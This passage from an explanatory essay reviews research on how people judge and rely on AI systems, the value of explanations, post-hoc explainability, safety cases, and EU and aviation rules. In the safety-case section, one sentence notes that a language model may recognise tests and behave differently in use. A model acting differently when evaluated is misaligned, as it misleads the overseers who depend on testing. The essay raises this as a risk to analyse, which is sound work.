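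Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience would correct this. They selected easy problems, on which people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and hard ones, on which people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. With equal numbers of each, the choices lead to the following average success rates:

| Who does the problems | Average success |
|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI does the hard ones | 72% |
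| AI does all of them | 66% |
| People do all of them | 50.5% |

Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, learned the result after each, and then made a final choice for each type of problem. For one group, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. In this group, 34% gave the AI every problem and 55% made the best choice. For the other group, the AI was presented as a neutral "black box" without the human touches. In that group, 15% gave the AI every problem and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

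Calling the model a black box therefore improved people's decisions, although they learned nothing about how it worked. The label probably discouraged them from assuming that a model that beat people at hard problems would also beat them at easy ones, so they relied on its record with each type. This partly supports the view that a tested record can be enough, but the participants had 60 results, and the final problems came from the same two sets.

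Projection can also lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually answers well. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some misread the question in a way that a person might. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice about brands of baby food. Among participants who saw the less understandable kind, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

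The parents were somewhat reasonable. A strange mistake suggests that a system's failures will be hard to anticipate, though it may be little evidence of how often they happen. A user who can't anticipate failures has to check more of the answers.

The effect does not appear in every study. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on one, three or five tasks out of ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. But people who saw errors on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than those who saw errors on hard ones (23 and 25 cents), a difference that could well be due to chance.

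Participants also reacted rather weakly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would value a try at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how people extend one observed success or failure to other tasks. They call this the human generalization function and write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′. It matters because people use a model where they expect it to succeed. If h(x | f) is the share of uses in which people give model f question x,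 and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's performance in use is

Σₓ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

When people choose what to ask a model based on what they have seen it do, rather than using a benchmark's fixed mix of questions, a better model can have a worse record. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it succeed at both arithmetic and multivariable calculus and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is wrong a third of the time.

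To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. The researchers therefore used BERT to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

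BERT learned to predict whether a person would revise an estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some of the survey participants' inferences were badly wrong. For example, after seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football puzzle, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

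Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. For each question, let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the person's belief that it will be right. The score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α is the importance of avoiding a wrong answer, relative to getting the benefit of a right one. A person who weighs the two in this way should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, this threshold is 50%, and if α is 99, it is 99%. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, which gives the following results for three of the models:

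| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at the 99% threshold, where the much weaker Alpaca had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models for too many questions when mistakes have serious consequences.

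The gap at 99% is small, though, and dividing by the highest possible total affects what it means. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people's average belief in its wrong answers was about 63%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. But GPT-4 gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model with Alpaca's figure is wrong on 60 questions out of 100, and one with GPT-4's figure is wrong on 20. People would wrongly trust the first about 37 times and the second about 13 times. The results are therefore evidence that people find a stronger model's mistakes slightly harder to foresee, but they don't show that people would have been safer with Alpaca.

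This comparison also relies on BERT to predict what people would believe, and the models are several years old. The arithmetic example does not depend on this evidence, because it is only meant to show that a better model could do worse in use.

Later work suggests the same possibility for decisions that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make choices involving risk, waiting for money, sharing, and strategic games, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate in their predictions.

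He and colleagues use a simple model to show how an improvement in AI can make users worse off when they overestimate how well its choices match their wishes. Suppose a user expects an AI's choices to be half as far from their wishes as they really are, and the harm grows with the square of the distance. The user then expects a quarter of the true harm. If the true harm is 5 and the effort of deciding personally is equivalent to a harm of 1, the user expects a harm of 1.25 from the AI and decides personally. If developers then reduce the true harm to 3, the user expects 0.75, lets the AI decide, and suffers a harm of 3 instead of 1.

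Developers' published results may encourage the same error. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of people who see strong benchmark gains and assume that these extend to a much wider range of untested tasks. Counterexamples may not be enough to correct such beliefs, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

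### Whether explanations improve reliance

If people misjudge a model because they can't see how it works, an explanation of each answer might help. Most of the explanations researchers have tested are short accounts for users, such as a list of the features that most influenced a decision. These explain much less than the mechanistic accounts Christiano wants.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with AI advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. An advantage of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Excluding the studies with a high risk of bias reduced this advantage to 0.07, which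 was not statistically significant.

Explanations also increase trust less than one might expect. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.194, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. But explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so participants still relied on it too little after seeing the explanations, and would have done much better by accepting every answer.

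A recent trial with doctors found a larger benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from text and images. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

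Some of this advantage probably came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4's output was equally correct in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes cases in which help could make the most difference. They conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch a model's errors, but their error figures give little support for this. Doctors accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those without an explanation.

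Doctors over-relied much more with the list of possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on it was wrong, they followed it in 63–80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one answer too early.

People may need to find out whether an explanation was any good before they can learn to use it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In most of the studies, participants were never told the correct answers. When they had explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination was 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they had both, it was about 0.30 better, though this estimate is imprecise and the true effect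 could be zero or negative.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for many important uses. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and nobody can give feedback about conditions that have not yet occurred.

The evidence from healthcare is similarly mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do, with good explanations among the factors that helped. But three of those 11 also reported problems with how clinicians relied on the AI, such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

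### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Many of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training by approximating or summarising what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that an approximation does not show people the model's actual reasoning. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn that such explanations offer "false hope" in medicine, because people may accept a plausible story that confirms what they already thought. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods for ranking input features by importance can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

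The bracket task shows how a post-hoc explanation can mislead even if it perfectly fits the answers it was tested on. Suppose a network follows the counting rule, and an explanation method searches for a simple description that matches its answers on familiar strings. "The network accepts properly nested strings" matches every one of them. A user who believes this will expect the network to reject "))((", which it accepts. The explanation is underspecified in the same way as the network, because the familiar strings fit both the nesting rule and the counting rule. Agreement on those strings therefore can't show which rule the network follows.

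*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that critics judge post-hoc explanations by the wrong standard. Critics ask how faithfully a simpler explanation describes the model. A scientist may care more about whether it reveals something about the natural phenomenon the model has learned to approximate, and science has always used simplified models that are not strictly true. Rudin prefers models that are simple enough to understand directly, but Oh points out that these also simplify the world they describe.

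Oh's defence has two parts. "Mediated understanding" means that scientists learn from a model by combining explanations of its behaviour with their own knowledge and further experiments. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation can be useful within stated limits even if it is not completely true. His example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Post-hoc methods showed that the best model drew on nerve structures and on two types of cell that researchers had considered less important than the insulin-producing beta cells. The researchers used such explanations to decide what to measure in the tissue itself, and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. The association remained after they controlled for age, sex and body mass index.

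Oh's argument is a good defence of post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses. The measurements were of tissue, so they would be just as sound if the explanation had completely misdescribed the network. For the same reason, they don't justify relying on the network's output for the next patient. In addition, Oh assumes from the start that the model approximates the phenomenon well, which is in doubt when conditions change.

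Oh replies to Ghassemi and colleagues that human experts also give overconfident explanations, and that explanations should be tested rather than abandoned. That is reasonable for scientists, who have time for further experiments, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually doesn't. The finding that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy suggests that Ghassemi and colleagues are right to worry. Oh accepts that his argument draws mainly on one case study, leaves out generative models and does not say how to measure whether an explanation is within its limits.

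### Where a safety case assumes generalisation

Institutions can't depend on each user to judge a model correctly. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, they often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence, and a reviewer can then challenge any step.

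Suppose a hospital wants to show that a network will miss fewer than 1% of tumours in its patients' scans. The network has found every tumour in 500 scans from other hospitals. The safety case might contain two claims:

1. At the hospitals that supplied the test scans, the network misses fewer than 0.6% of tumours.
2. At the new hospital, its miss rate will be no more than 0.4 percentage points higher.

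Together, these two claims imply the main claim. The rule of three supports the first, since 3/500 is 0.6%. The second is the assumption about generalisation, and the 500 scans provide no direct evidence for it. If reviewers give the first claim a 5% chance of being false and the second a 10% chance, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. Testing another 50,000 scans from the same hospitals might remove nearly all doubt about the first claim, but it would leave the 10% doubt about the second.

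The hospital could support the second claim by testing the network on its own scans. The results would apply to patients from the same source as those scans, until the hospital bought a new scanner or the developer updated the network. A safety case for a language model needs a further claim that the model behaves in use as it did in testing, which is hard to support if the model can recognise tests.

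Safety cases often include claims about people too. Suppose the network's diagnosis is wrong in 5% of cases and an inexperienced radiologist checks every diagnosis. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right only about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. At that rate, 4% of cases would still end in error. If these radiologists are right about 80% of the time on their own, an estimate based on that figure would be only 1%. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of how people perform when they can see the model's advice.

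### What two European regimes require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require a mechanistic account of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state a system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no general figure.

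What counts as "foreseeable" depends on an assumption about generalisation. A provider of the bracket network who had never thought of strings like "))((" could honestly state the network's accuracy but leave out the one circumstance that mattered. Article 10 reduces this risk by requiring training and test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. It is doubtful that awareness is enough, given how much wrong suggestions influenced even very experienced radiologists.

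Many of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

Aviation guidance deals with generalisation more directly. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, known as its operational design domain. For a network that finds runways in camera images, these might include the types of runway, the weather and the time of day. Applicants have to show that their data cover this domain, provide quantified bounds on how well the model generalises, and monitor whether inputs stay within the domain while the system is in use. EASA also asks for explanations suited to the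 people who need them, including flight crews and engineers.

Existing generalisation bounds apply only to inputs from the same source as the data, so their usefulness depends on how well the applicant has described the domain. If nobody thought to include wet runways at sunset, a bound calculated from other images won't reveal the gap, and a monitor will detect it only if it measures something that changes at sunset. But an EASA reviewer can at least see which conditions the applicant claims to cover and ask what is missing, whereas under the AI Act much depends on which circumstances the provider foresaw.

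The two regimes overlap less than they seem to. For most aircraft systems, the AI Act requires EU aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account rather than applying those requirements directly. EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.
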